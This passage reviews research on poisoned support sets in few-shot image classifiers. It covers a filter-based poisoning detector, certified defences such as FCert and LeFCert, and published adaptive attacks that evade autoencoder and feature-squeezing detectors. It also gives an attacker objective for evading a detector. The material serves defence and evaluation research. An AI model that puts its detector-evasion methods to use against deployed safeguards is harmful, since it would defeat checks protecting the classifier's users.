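Tan and colleagues' detector therefore ignores whether the held-out image gets the right label. It measures how much the classifier's scores for that image change when the other images pass through a filter. For each class, the defender

1. holds out one support image x at random and calls the other K − 1 images A,
2. computes the classifier's scores for x with A as the class's support images,
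3. passes the images in A, but not x, through a filter r that alters them slightly,
4. computes the scores for x again with r(A) in place of A, and
5. adds up the changes.

The result is the adversarial score

U = Σⱼ |zⱼ(x; r(A)) − zⱼ(x; A)|, summed over all N classes j

where zⱼ is the score for class j before conversion to a probability. If U is above a threshold u₀, the defender treats the class's whole support set as poisoned. The method doesn't identify which images are responsible.

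In the three classifiers that Tan and colleagues tested, other classes' images don't affect a class's score, so filtering A can change only one term of the sum. U therefore measures how much filtering A changes the held-out image's match with its own class.

A good filter should disrupt the finely tuned pixel pattern of a poisoned image but leave the content of a clean one almost intact. In the example above, suppose the defender holds out the middle image. Then x and the average of A are both at 0, and a filter that moves the clean average by 0.2 raises the squared distance between them from 0 to 0.04. After the attack, x and the average of A are both at −10. If the filter undoes 40% of the attacker's shift, the average moves to −6 while the unfiltered x stays at −10, and the squared distance rises from 0 to 16. The high self-similarity that defeats the simple check helps the defender here,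 because the images agree so closely before filtering.

A defender could set the threshold by computing U for clean support sets and choosing a value that a given share, such as 5%, of them exceed. This would require no poisoned examples. But the defender has to check every class, and with a 5% false-alarm rate per class, a 5-way task has about a 23% chance of at least one false alarm.

### The filters

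The main filter is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. Tan and colleagues first trained one to reproduce the pixels of clean images, but it detected poisoned sets poorly. A reconstruction can look accurate and still have different features from the original, so filtering can change the scores of clean sets too.

They therefore trained the autoencoder further to reproduce each image's features in the few-shot classifier. For a training image x and its reconstruction x̂, the loss is

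0.01 · ‖x − x̂‖² / √dim(x) + ‖φ(x) − φ(x̂)‖² / √dim(φ(x))

averaged over the training images, where dim is the number of values in a vector. The first term compares pixels, and the second compares features. The autoencoder learned only from clean images of the meta-training classes, but its reconstructions of clean images from new classes also left the scores nearly unchanged. The researchers avoided an earlier method that trains an autoencoder on classification errors, because a new class has too few labelled images for that.

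Making the autoencoder also preserve the classifier's final scores did not improve detection. This was tested only on RelationNet, where detection of PGD stayed the same and detection of the Carlini–Wagner variant became slightly worse.

They compared the autoencoder with four simpler filters.

- Median filtering replaces each pixel with the median of a 2 × 2 neighbourhood.
- Bit reduction rounds pixel values to fewer levels, in this case from 256 to 64.
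- Total variation minimization picks pixels at random and reconstructs the image from them, favouring small differences between neighbouring pixels.
- The noise filter adds random values drawn from a normal distribution.

*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) had earlier used total variation minimization to clean up test images for ordinary classifiers.

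### How well the detector worked

Tan and colleagues report results as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned set scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, poisoned sets tend to score lower than clean ones, so flagging low scores instead of high ones would work better.

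Each cell in the table gives the lowest and highest AUROC over the two datasets and two attacks, again at the stronger attack settings.

| Filter | RelationNet | Cross-Attention Network | Prototypical Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-preserving autoencoder | 0.974–0.999 | 0.988–0.999 | 0.942–0.999 |
| Median filtering | 0.899–0.998 | 0.963–0.995 | 0.929–0.998 |
| Total variation minimization | 0.520–0.813 | 0.938–0.983 | 0.928–0.999 |
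| Noise | 0.455–0.779 | 0.007–0.868 | 0.885–0.998 |
| Bit reduction, rule reversed | 0.297–0.518 | 0.938–0.999 | 0.057–0.422 |

The autoencoder had or tied for the highest AUROC in all twelve combinations of classifier, dataset and attack, and it performed well against the weaker attacks. Median filtering needs no training and did almost as well, with an AUROC that never fell below 0.899. The other three filters worked with some classifiers and failed with others.

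Two general-purpose outlier detectors served as baselines. ODIN adjusts an image slightly to make the classifier more confident and flags the image if its highest class probability is still low. An isolation forest splits the data at random until each point is separated from the rest, and treats points that need few splits as unusual. Both did well in some settings and badly in others. The isolation forest was unreliable even though the researchers had used some poisoned images to choose the number of trees, an advantage the autoencoder did not have.

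A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a detector will be useful. If one class in 1,000 is poisoned and the threshold flags 5% of clean classes, a detector that catches every poisoned class will still raise about 50 false alarms for each one. Someone building a single classifier may be willing to replace a few suspicious photographs, but a company processing thousands of support sets would need a much stricter threshold. AUROC summarizes performance over all thresholds, so the company can't use it to work out how many poisoned sets would get through at that threshold.

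The results are also averages over the attacked classes, which may hide differences in the threshold each class needs. Suppose one class has scores of 1 for clean sets and 3 for poisoned sets, and another has scores of 4 for clean sets and 8 for poisoned sets. The AUROC is 1 for each class, but any threshold that catches the first class's poisoned sets also flags the second class's clean sets. A user with five images of a new class can't tell which threshold the class needs.

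### Changes in scores or wrong labels?

Tan and colleagues also tried a detector that uses predicted labels. It holds out each of the K images in turn, filters the others, and counts how often the classifier mislabels the held-out image. With the autoencoder, it still worked well for the Cross-Attention Network (AUROC 0.821 to 0.998). For RelationNet, the AUROC ranged from 0.326, well below random guessing, to 0.723.

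Self-similarity explains how a detector can do so badly. If filtering weakens the perturbations without removing them, the classifier may still use poisoned images to label one another correctly, while making its usual errors on clean images. The poisoned set then produces fewer errors than the clean one. With Prototypical Networks and median filtering, AUROC was between 0 and 0.004 for the label-based version and at least 0.929 for the version based on changes in scores. The label-based version discards score changes that don't change the label, even when they are large.

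The researchers conclude that scores are more informative than labels. This holds for the autoencoder and the median filter in every setting, but not for total variation minimization with RelationNet. With that combination, labels gave a higher AUROC (0.764 to 0.891) than scores did on both datasets and against both attacks.

### When only some of the images are poisoned

Detection is harder when the attacker alters only one image. In a test on the Cross-Attention Network with the autoencoder, the AUROC fell on both datasets, although the detector still did better than chance. One time in five, the altered image is held out, so it isn't filtered. Otherwise it is one of four filtered images, and undoing its shift moves their average only a quarter as far as it would if all four had been altered. Tan and colleagues suggest averaging U over several choices of held-out image, which should help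 when the altered image is held out but won't make up for the smaller shift in the average.

They are somewhat reassured that altering one image also made their attack much less successful. Other attacks may not weaken in this way. The joint attack by Oldewage and colleagues did severe damage with only a fifth of each class's images altered, or one per class in a 5-shot task. Nobody has reported how well the detector works against it.

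The method also needs at least two images per class, one to hold out and one to filter, so it can't protect one-shot tasks. With K = 2, it would compare one image with only one other. All the published tests used K = 5.

### Does it work against any attack?

Tan and colleagues describe their detector as attack-agnostic, meaning that it doesn't depend on knowing the attack. Its autoencoder learns without poisoned examples, and the detector caught two attacks that work quite differently. But both attacks are meant to make the classifier fail on one class, and neither is designed to evade the detector.

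The method assumes that filtering changes the scores of poisoned sets more than those of clean sets. With bit reduction as the filter, however, the researchers found better detection with the opposite rule, which flags sets whose scores change too little. They used this reversed rule for all three classifiers, but it did not work well for all of them. On CUB, its AUROC for Prototypical Networks under PGD was 0.057, so the original rule would have given 0.943.

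One possible explanation is that rounding to 64 levels is too mild to remove a perturbation of up to 12 brightness levels. If the attack has also moved the images to a region where their features are less sensitive to small changes, rounding would affect them less than it affects clean images. Whatever the reason, a defender would have to test the filter on poisoned examples to learn which rule to use, and the right rule for one classifier could be wrong for another. The autoencoder and median filter worked without a reversal, but choosing them still depended on experiments with known attacks.

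### Attackers who know about the detector

An adaptive attacker designs the attack with the defence in mind. Tan and colleagues tested no such attacker. A white-box attacker who also has the filter could add the detector's score to the optimization problem and

maximize J(δ) − λ · Σᵢ max(Uᵢ − u₀, 0), summed over the K possible held-out images i

Here J is the loss on clean queries, Uᵢ is the adversarial score when image i is held out, and λ sets the weight of the detection penalty. The penalty is zero once every score is below the threshold, so the attacker can concentrate on causing errors. Gradients can pass through the autoencoder because it is a neural network.

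Similar attacks on ordinary image classifiers have defeated defences like this one. The MagNet defence uses autoencoders to detect and clean up altered test images. On CIFAR-10 it also compares the classifier's outputs before and after reconstruction, much as U does. *MagNet* (2017) reports 99.5% accuracy on handwritten digits and 93.7% on CIFAR-10 under one version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which reduced undefended accuracy to zero.

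Later that year, Carlini and Wagner bypassed MagNet in 99% of attempts on digits and 100% on CIFAR-10 (*MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, 2017). Without access to the defender's autoencoders, they trained 32 of their own and used a penalty like the one above to find images that fooled the classifier without setting off any of them. Evading MagNet required perturbations about 37% larger on digits and 50% larger on CIFAR-10. Keeping the autoencoders secret would therefore offer limited protection if an attacker could train similar ones.

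An attacker can get past a detector without knowing it exists. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L₁-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that MagNet failed against such an attacker, who limited the sum of the absolute pixel changes instead of the usual measures of perturbation size.

The median filter and bit reduction come from feature squeezing, a defence that flags a test image if filtering changes the classifier's output too much. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked a detector that combined the two filters and found undetected adversarial versions of every image they tried, on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the average perturbation was very small, though almost three times as large as without the defence. The detector also rated the altered images as less suspicious than the originals, with an average detection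 score of 0.168 compared with 0.225. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, got past the same kind of detector just by using stronger settings for standard attacks.

Filters that block gradients are not safe either. Guo and colleagues thought total variation minimization worked partly because it is random and an attacker can't differentiate through it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes how an attacker can overcome the randomness by averaging gradients over many runs, and the lack of a usable gradient by running the real filter when computing predictions but treating it as if it did nothing when computing gradients. This reduced the accuracy of a classifier protected by Guo and colleagues' strongest defence to 0%. The same methods completely defeated six of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning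 conference that year, and partly defeated a seventh.

Evading a support-set detector may be harder than evading a defence against altered test images. An attacker who alters a test image needs only one wrong prediction from a fixed classifier. A poisoned support set has to pass the check whichever image the defender holds out, and still cause errors on queries the attacker hasn't seen, perhaps in a task that includes classes the attacker doesn't know. The attacker could also have to use less damaging perturbations to reduce the effect of filtering. On the other hand, the attacker can adjust more than 138,000 colour values in a support set of five 96 × 96 pixel images.

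Koh and colleagues' results suggest that the extra constraints on an attacker don't necessarily protect the defender. Their attacks also had to affect a model's training while evading a detector, and they succeeded, though only with linear classifiers and larger training sets. Existing attacks that ignored the defences failed against the same detectors. Tan and colleagues' detector is similarly useful against an attacker who doesn't expect it, but its AUROC figures don't measure how well it works against one who does.

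### Newer detectors for support sets

In newer work on deliberate poisoning, researchers including Wang and colleagues and Lai and colleagues seek guarantees that don't depend on detecting the poisoned images. Researchers still publish detectors for support sets, but the recent ones target accidental errors such as wrong labels.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-guided Diffusion for Noise Few-Shot Learning*, start from the observation that features of clean images from one class vary mainly in a few directions. Their method estimates those directions from the K support images and measures how much of each image's feature vector lies outside them:

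eᵢ = ‖φ(xᵢ) − UₖUₖᵀφ(xᵢ)‖²

Here the columns of Uₖ are the k main directions. The method also measures how well each image agrees with a vector representing the meaning of the class. It flags an image that fails both tests and generates replacement features for it, since discarding one image in five loses a large share of the data.

With a CLIP feature extractor, accuracy on 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet tasks fell from 90.6% with correct labels to 80.0% with 40% of the labels swapped and 63.8% with 60% swapped. The other tests used unrelated images as noise, and none of the listed tests used adversarial perturbations.

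Whole-class poisoning would probably pass the first test. If the attacker shifts all five images in the same direction, that direction becomes one of the main directions of the class, and the shift adds little to eᵢ. The second test is more promising if the class vector comes from the class name, which the attacker can't change by altering pixels. But the method flags only images that fail both tests, so a mismatch with the class name alone would not be enough.

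Ye, Mei and colleagues, in *DDSF*, also filter out anomalous support images and repair them, again to deal with noise and images that don't belong to the class. They criticize earlier filters for discarding "hard positives", unusual but correctly labelled images. Any detector of poisoned images has the same problem, since a real photo of an albino blackbird may look more suspicious than five coordinated poisoned images.

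For classifiers built on CLIP, a user could compare each support image directly with its class name, without using the other images. An attack that moves a class's features far from its real queries may well move them away from its name too. This check would also work with a single image per class, but it would be weak for classes whose names CLIP represents poorly. An attacker with a copy of CLIP could also optimize the poisoned images to keep matching the name.

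## Can a few-shot classifier be made to tolerate poisoned support images?

Researchers have tried two ways to make a few-shot classifier tolerate poisoned support images without having to identify them. Adversarial training trains the model on altered images in advance, so that similar ones will do less damage later. Certified methods change how the classifier combines its support images, so that a limited number of bad ones provably cannot change a prediction. The first certified method for few-shot classification, FCert by Wang and colleagues, can tolerate up to two poisoned images out of five in every class, but it offers no guarantee once the attacker controls most of a class.

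### Adversarial training

Adversarial training repeatedly creates altered images that fool the current model and trains the model to label them correctly. The early few-shot versions were meant mainly to defend against altered queries. ADML (2018) mixes clean and altered images in MAML's training episodes, including their support sets. According to *Long-term Cross Adversarial Training* (2021), ADML works only with MAML and does poorly against stronger attacks such as PGD. Adversarial querying (2019) works with many kinds of few-shot learner. In each episode, the model adapts to a clean support set and then trains on altered queries.

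Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Defensive Few-shot Adversarial Learning*, explicitly assume that the attacker can alter queries but has no access to the support set. Their training looks for the network weights that

minimize Σ [L(f(x; g(S)), y) + max L(f(x + δ; g(S)), y)], summed over training episodes and their queries

where the maximum is over perturbations δ within the limit ε. The support set S is clean in both terms.

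Training a classifier to resist altered queries may also partly protect it against poisoned support images, because a network whose features hardly move when pixels change slightly would resist both. But training on altered queries penalizes only the movements that make a query look more like another class. Suppose features are single numbers, a class's support images lie at 0 and a rival prototype lies at 4. A perturbation that moves a query to −20 is harmless, since the query is still closer to 0 than to 4, so the training does little to prevent it. The same movement in one of five support images shifts their mean, which is the class's prototype, to −4. A clean query at 1.5 is then 5.5 from its own prototype and 2.5 from the rival, so the classifier mislabels it.

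Li and colleagues add a term that pulls the features of each altered query towards those of the original. The term also penalizes harmless changes to the features, so it might help more against poisoned support images than against altered queries, but their threat model excludes support poisoning.

In their 2021 workshop paper on ASP, their joint poisoning attack, Oldewage and colleagues also propose a form of adversarial training and report that it significantly improves robustness against both poisoned support sets and altered queries. In their 2022 paper, they leave developing more robust models to future work.

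Training against poisoning would take roughly a hundred times as much computation as ordinary training if every episode ran all 100 steps of ASP. The protection may also not extend to new classes, as happened when Agarwal and colleagues trained on harmful support sets of genuine photographs. A classifier that withstands known attacks may still fail against a stronger one, which is the main argument for certified methods.

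### How FCert compares a query with a class

FCert leaves the feature extractor alone and changes only the final comparison. For each class, it measures the distance from the query's features to those of each of the K support images and sorts the results, so that d(1) ≤ d(2) ≤ … ≤ d(K). It then discards the K′ smallest and K′ largest distances and averages the rest:

R = Σ d(i) / (K − 2K′), summed over i from K′ + 1 to K − K′

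The query gets the label of the class with the smallest R, which Wang and colleagues call the robust distance.

This is close to what a prototype classifier does. With squared Euclidean distance and no trimming, R would equal the squared distance from the query to the class's prototype, plus the average squared distance of the class's images from that prototype. The untrimmed method would therefore be a prototype classifier that penalizes classes whose images vary a lot.

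The trimming provides the protection. Wang and colleagues set K′ to (K − 1)/2, rounded down, which is the largest value that leaves any distances to average. If K is odd, this makes R the median distance. In their tests, heavier trimming increased certified accuracy and had little effect on accuracy without an attack.

### The worst an attacker can do

Suppose the attacker replaces t images of one class, where t is no larger than K′. The new images can lie at any distance from the query, but this has a limited effect on the sorted list. Before the attack, at least i + t of the distances are no larger than d(i + t). The attacker can change at most t of these, so at least i of them remain, and the new i-th smallest distance can't exceed d(i + t). The same reasoning from the other end shows that it can't fall below d(i − t). This gives

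largest possible R = Σ d(i + t) / (K − 2K′)

smallest possible R = Σ d(i − t) / (K − 2K′)

with the sums over the same i as before.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a class whose distances are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and K′ = 1. Without an attack, FCert discards 1 and 5 and averages 2, 3 and 4 to get 3. The attacker does the most damage by moving the nearest image at least as far away as the farthest one. If its distance rises from 1 to 1,000, the sorted list becomes 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1,000. FCert discards 2 and 1,000, and R is 4, whereas a plain average would rise from 3 to 202.8. R would still be 4 if the new distance were a million.

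If the attacker replaces more than K′ images, at least one of the new distances can remain in the average, and R can become as large as the distance measure allows.

A prediction is safe if the largest possible R of the predicted class is smaller than the smallest possible R of every other class. The certified poisoning size is the largest T for which this holds. The next table adds two made-up rival classes to the example and uses K′ = 2, so R is the median.

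| Images altered in each class | Correct class (distances 1 to 5), largest R | Far rival (6 to 10), smallest R | Near rival (3 to 7), smallest R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 3 |

The prediction is safe against the far rival even if the attacker alters two images in each class, because 5 is less than 6. One altered image in each class is enough for a tie with the near rival at 4. If the attacker can alter only one image in total, the prediction is still safe, because altering one in the correct class gives 4 against 5 and altering one in the near rival gives 3 against 4. The certified poisoning size for this query is therefore 1 if T is a total and 0 if T applies to each class.

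When T limits the total number of poisoned images across all classes, FCert checks every way of dividing that total between the predicted class and one rival. It can ignore attacks that also poison other classes, since the attacker would waste the images placed there.

### Why the bound is tight

An attacker can reach these limits by copying images already in the support set. In the example with K′ = 1, they could replace the image at distance 1 with a second copy of the image at distance 5. The distances become 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5, and R is 4. To bring a rival closer, they would copy the rival's nearest image. Wang and colleagues use such copies to prove that an attacker who poisons one more image than the certified size can change the prediction or produce a tie. No analysis of FCert could therefore certify a larger number unless it restricted how the attacker can change the images.

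Attackers often face restrictions in practice. A user might notice duplicate images, and an attacker limited to small pixel changes may be unable to move an image's features far enough for the attack to work. Against such attackers, FCert may tolerate more poisoned images than its guarantee covers.

Wang and colleagues define the certified poisoning size using the clean support set, which a victim doesn't have. But the guarantee also works when the size is computed from the suspect set, because the number of images that differ between the two sets is the same in both directions. If the sets differ in at most T images and this size is at least T, the clean set would have given the same label. That label could still be wrong, because the guarantee covers only the effect of poisoning.

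### Certified accuracy and cost

Certified accuracy is the share of test queries that a method labels correctly with a certified poisoning size of at least T. It is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack of size T.

Wang and colleagues compared FCert with three older certified methods, all of which rely on voting.

- Bagging builds 1,000 classifiers, each from a few randomly chosen support images.
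- Partitioning, or DPA, divides the support set into K separate parts and builds one classifier from each, so T poisoned images can change at most T votes.
- The nearest-neighbour method takes a vote among the K support images closest to the query.

Wang and colleagues report that, in the CLIP and DINOv2 tests described earlier, FCert consistently had higher certified accuracy than the other three methods on CUB, CIFAR-FS and tieredImageNet. Without an attack, it was about as accurate as ordinary few-shot classifiers. They attribute this to better use of high-quality features. FCert uses the distances between the query and the classes, while a vote records only which class was closest.

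Lai and colleagues later repeated part of the comparison, without bagging, on 5-way 10-shot tasks with CLIP. Each cell in the table gives certified accuracy in percent for T = 0, 1 and 3, where T is the total number of poisoned images.

| Method | CIFAR-FS | tieredImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 80 / 76 / 48 | 82 / 76 / 56 | 86 / 78 / 46 |
| Partitioning | 88 / 86 / 60 | 88 / 82 / 66 | 94 / 92 / 66 |
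| FCert | 88 / 84 / 72 | 92 / 88 / 70 | 96 / 88 / 66 |

FCert's advantage over partitioning is less consistent here. Partitioning did slightly better at T = 1 on two datasets and equally well at T = 3 on CUB. Each figure comes from only 50 queries, so one query changes a figure by two percentage points, and the small differences may be due to chance. FCert clearly beat the nearest-neighbour method at T = 3.

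Trimming can also discard useful information when the features are less reliable. Lai and colleagues tested the same methods on CiteSeer, a citation network of scientific papers, where the task is to identify each paper's subject. Without an attack, FCert classified 53% of papers correctly and partitioning 65%. At T = 3, however, FCert's certified accuracy was 19% and partitioning's was 16%.

FCert adds almost no computation. In tests by Wang and colleagues on CUB with CLIP features, it took an average of 7.6 milliseconds per query to build the classifier and 0.36 to use it. A prototype classifier took 8.7 and 0.34 milliseconds, and bagging took 284 and 14. FCert also worked on text, with higher certified accuracy than the other methods in sorting newsgroup posts by topic using features from Google's and OpenAI's commercial models.

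### The ceiling

With K support images per class, FCert can certify a prediction against at most (K − 1)/2 poisoned images per class, rounded down. That is two out of five, four out of ten or seven out of fifteen. With one or two images per class, the limit is zero, so FCert can't protect one-shot or two-shot tasks. The limit is the same if poisoned images are counted across all classes, because the attacker can put them all in one class.

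When the attacker can alter equally many images in every class, no classifier that learns the classes only from the support set can always tolerate changes to half or more of each class's images. Suppose a user has five photographs labelled "cat" and five labelled "dog". The attacker replaces three of the cats with dogs and three of the dogs with cats, without changing the labels. The user would have the same support set if "cat" meant dog, "dog" meant cat, and the attacker had replaced only two images in each class. A classifier that always tolerates two replacements per class must therefore call cats dogs here, so it can't also tolerate three.

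FCert's limit is high enough to cover some of the attacks described earlier. In a 5-shot task, ASP usually poisons 20% of each class, or one image, and FCert can tolerate up to two. The guarantee doesn't cover the attack by Tan and colleagues, however large K is, because that attack alters a class's whole support set. If all five images of a class move away from its real queries, their median distance also grows.

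Queries also differ in how much poisoning they can withstand, so many predictions lose their guarantee before the attacker reaches the ceiling. Lai and colleagues measured FCert's certified accuracy on one 5-way 10-shot CIFAR-FS task with 100 queries per class:

| Poisoned images in total (T) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 85% | 80% | 72% | 61% | 37% | 0% |

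Wang and colleagues also assume that the feature extractor is trustworthy and that the attacker doesn't alter the query, so the guarantee doesn't cover backdoors. They suggest combining FCert with a certified defence against altered queries.

### Does the class name raise the ceiling?

In October 2025, Lai and colleagues proposed LeFCert, which adds class names to FCert for models such as CLIP. Let t be the features of a short text such as "a photo of a sparrow". For each class, LeFCert computes

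R = P + λ · Q · dist(φ(x), t)

P is the sum of the distances from the query to the class's support images, after the same trimming as in FCert. Q is the trimmed average distance from the support images to the text, and λ is a constant, set to 25 in the image experiments. The query gets the label of the class with the smallest R.

The last factor depends only on the query and the class name, so poisoning can't change it. In the earlier example with K′ = 2, altering one image per class made the near rival tie with the correct class. Suppose λQ is 2 for both classes because all their images are equally far from their class's text, and the query is at distance 1 from the correct class's text and 3 from the rival's. The text then adds 2 to the correct class's R and 6 to the rival's. Even if the attacker alters two images in each class, the correct class has an R of at most 5 + 2 = 7 and the rival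 at least 3 + 6 = 9.

Lai and colleagues explain that the text should have more influence when the support images lie close to it, but in their formula the text's weight, λQ, grows as the images move away. The mismatch arises where they replace similarities with distances, and it doesn't affect the proof.

At T = 3, LeFCert raised certified accuracy from FCert's 72% to 96% on CIFAR-FS, from 70% to 92% on tieredImageNet and from 66% to 84% on CUB. Accuracy without an attack rose by 10 percentage points on CIFAR-FS and 6 on tieredImageNet but stayed at 96% on CUB.

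The text did not increase the maximum number of poisoned images that could be tolerated in these tests. With five of ten images poisoned, LeFCert and FCert both had zero certified accuracy on every dataset. Lai and colleagues derive limits on R beyond half a class if K′ is small enough, but these rely on cosine distance never exceeding 2, a fact FCert could also use without any text.

LeFCert multiplies the text distance by Q, which helps explain this result. An attacker who controls most of a rival class's support images can bring Q towards zero by choosing images very close to the class's text. This cancels the text term, no matter how little the query resembles the class's name.

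A fixed weight w on the text would avoid this. If P were an average cosine distance, poisoning could change it by at most 2. A prediction would then be safe, even with every support image poisoned, whenever the query was closer to the correct class's text than to any other class's text by more than 2/w. But those predictions would depend only on the text, as they do when CLIP works without a support set, so the guarantee would be useful only for classes that CLIP already recognizes well by name.

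### Higher limits for tiny changes

Lai and colleagues also developed two variants that certify predictions beyond half a class by limiting how much the attacker can change each image. LeFCert-L adds random noise to 1,000 copies of an image and averages their features. In the averaged features, a pixel change of size r, measured as ‖δ‖₂, causes a shift of at most

√(2/π) · r/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With their settings of r = 0.1 and σ = 1, this is about 0.08, so even altering every support image has a limited effect. LeFCert-LD also uses an image-generating model to remove the noise before extracting the features. The table shows certified accuracy on tieredImageNet, again in 5-way 10-shot tasks.

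| Method | Changes covered | T = 0 | T = 3 | T = 5 | T = 7 | T = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCert | Any | 92% | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LeFCert | Any | 98% | 92% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LeFCert-L | ‖δ‖₂ ≤ 0.1 | 84% | 42% | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| LeFCert-LD | ‖δ‖₂ ≤ 0.1 | 96% | 74% | 62% | 48% | 28% |

These figures cover only extremely small changes, so they don't offer a practical way past the ceiling. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker spreads the change evenly over a 224 × 224 image, each colour value can move by only about 0.07 of a brightness level. Saving the image as an ordinary file would erase that change. A perturbation of 8 levels in every colour value, which is within the range of the attacks described earlier, is about 120 times too large for these figures to cover.

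LeFCert-LD is also slow. It took 3,678 seconds to process ten tieredImageNet tasks with five queries each, compared with 5.5 seconds for LeFCert.

A third variant, LeFCert-C, keeps the original threat model but considers many queries together. Suppose an attacker can alter one image, and one query fails only if a cat image is altered while another fails only if a dog image is altered. Neither query is safe when checked separately, but no single attack can make both fail. Counting this way raised certified accuracy on tieredImageNet from 71% to 85% at T = 4, but it was still zero at T = 5.

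### Choosing and checking the images

With certified methods, it matters how many images of a class one attacker could control. Suppose each source of images has a 10% chance of being compromised, independently of the others. If all five images of a class come from one source, the attacker controls the whole class 10% of the time. If each comes from a different source, the attacker controls three or more only 0.9% of the time, and FCert can potentially tolerate the cases where the attacker controls two or fewer.

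Using more sources could make an attack more likely to succeed unless the classifier tolerates poisoned images. The chance that at least one of the five sources is compromised is 41%, and one strongly altered image can shift an ordinary average. The sources must also be independent, since several websites may copy the same picture and one attacker may buy several expired domains.

FCert could also help with rare classes. With five support images, it can tolerate at most two poisoned ones. In the earlier example, where the attacker controlled four of the 20 available images, a random choice of five would exceed that limit only 3% of the time.

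A user who takes the photographs or collects them directly from a trusted colleague can record file hashes immediately and use them to detect later edits. The hashes can't show that a picture was clean when the user recorded its hash.

Software can also help decide which images to inspect. *Advances in Meta-Learning, Robustness, and Second-Order Optimisation in Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis, presents Meta-LOO, which scores how much each example matters and can detect noisy or out-of-place data. Scoring images one by one is less promising against coordinated poisoning, because each poisoned image is consistent with other poisoned images.

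A user could better detect an attack on a whole class by keeping a few trusted photographs out of the support set and testing the classifier on them. The strongest attacks by Tan and colleagues made classifiers mislabel nearly every clean query of the attacked class, so the classifier would probably mislabel all the trusted photographs of that class. RelationNet's ordinary error rate on miniImageNet is 27.3%, so if its errors were independent, it would mislabel three out of three trusted photographs of an unpoisoned class only about 2% of the time.

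Someone with three trusted photographs per class could also build a small classifier from those alone. Using them as a check makes more sense when the untrusted support set is much larger, for example 15 images per class, because a clean set of that size would likely give better accuracy. The check would miss a backdoor because the trusted photographs don't contain the trigger.
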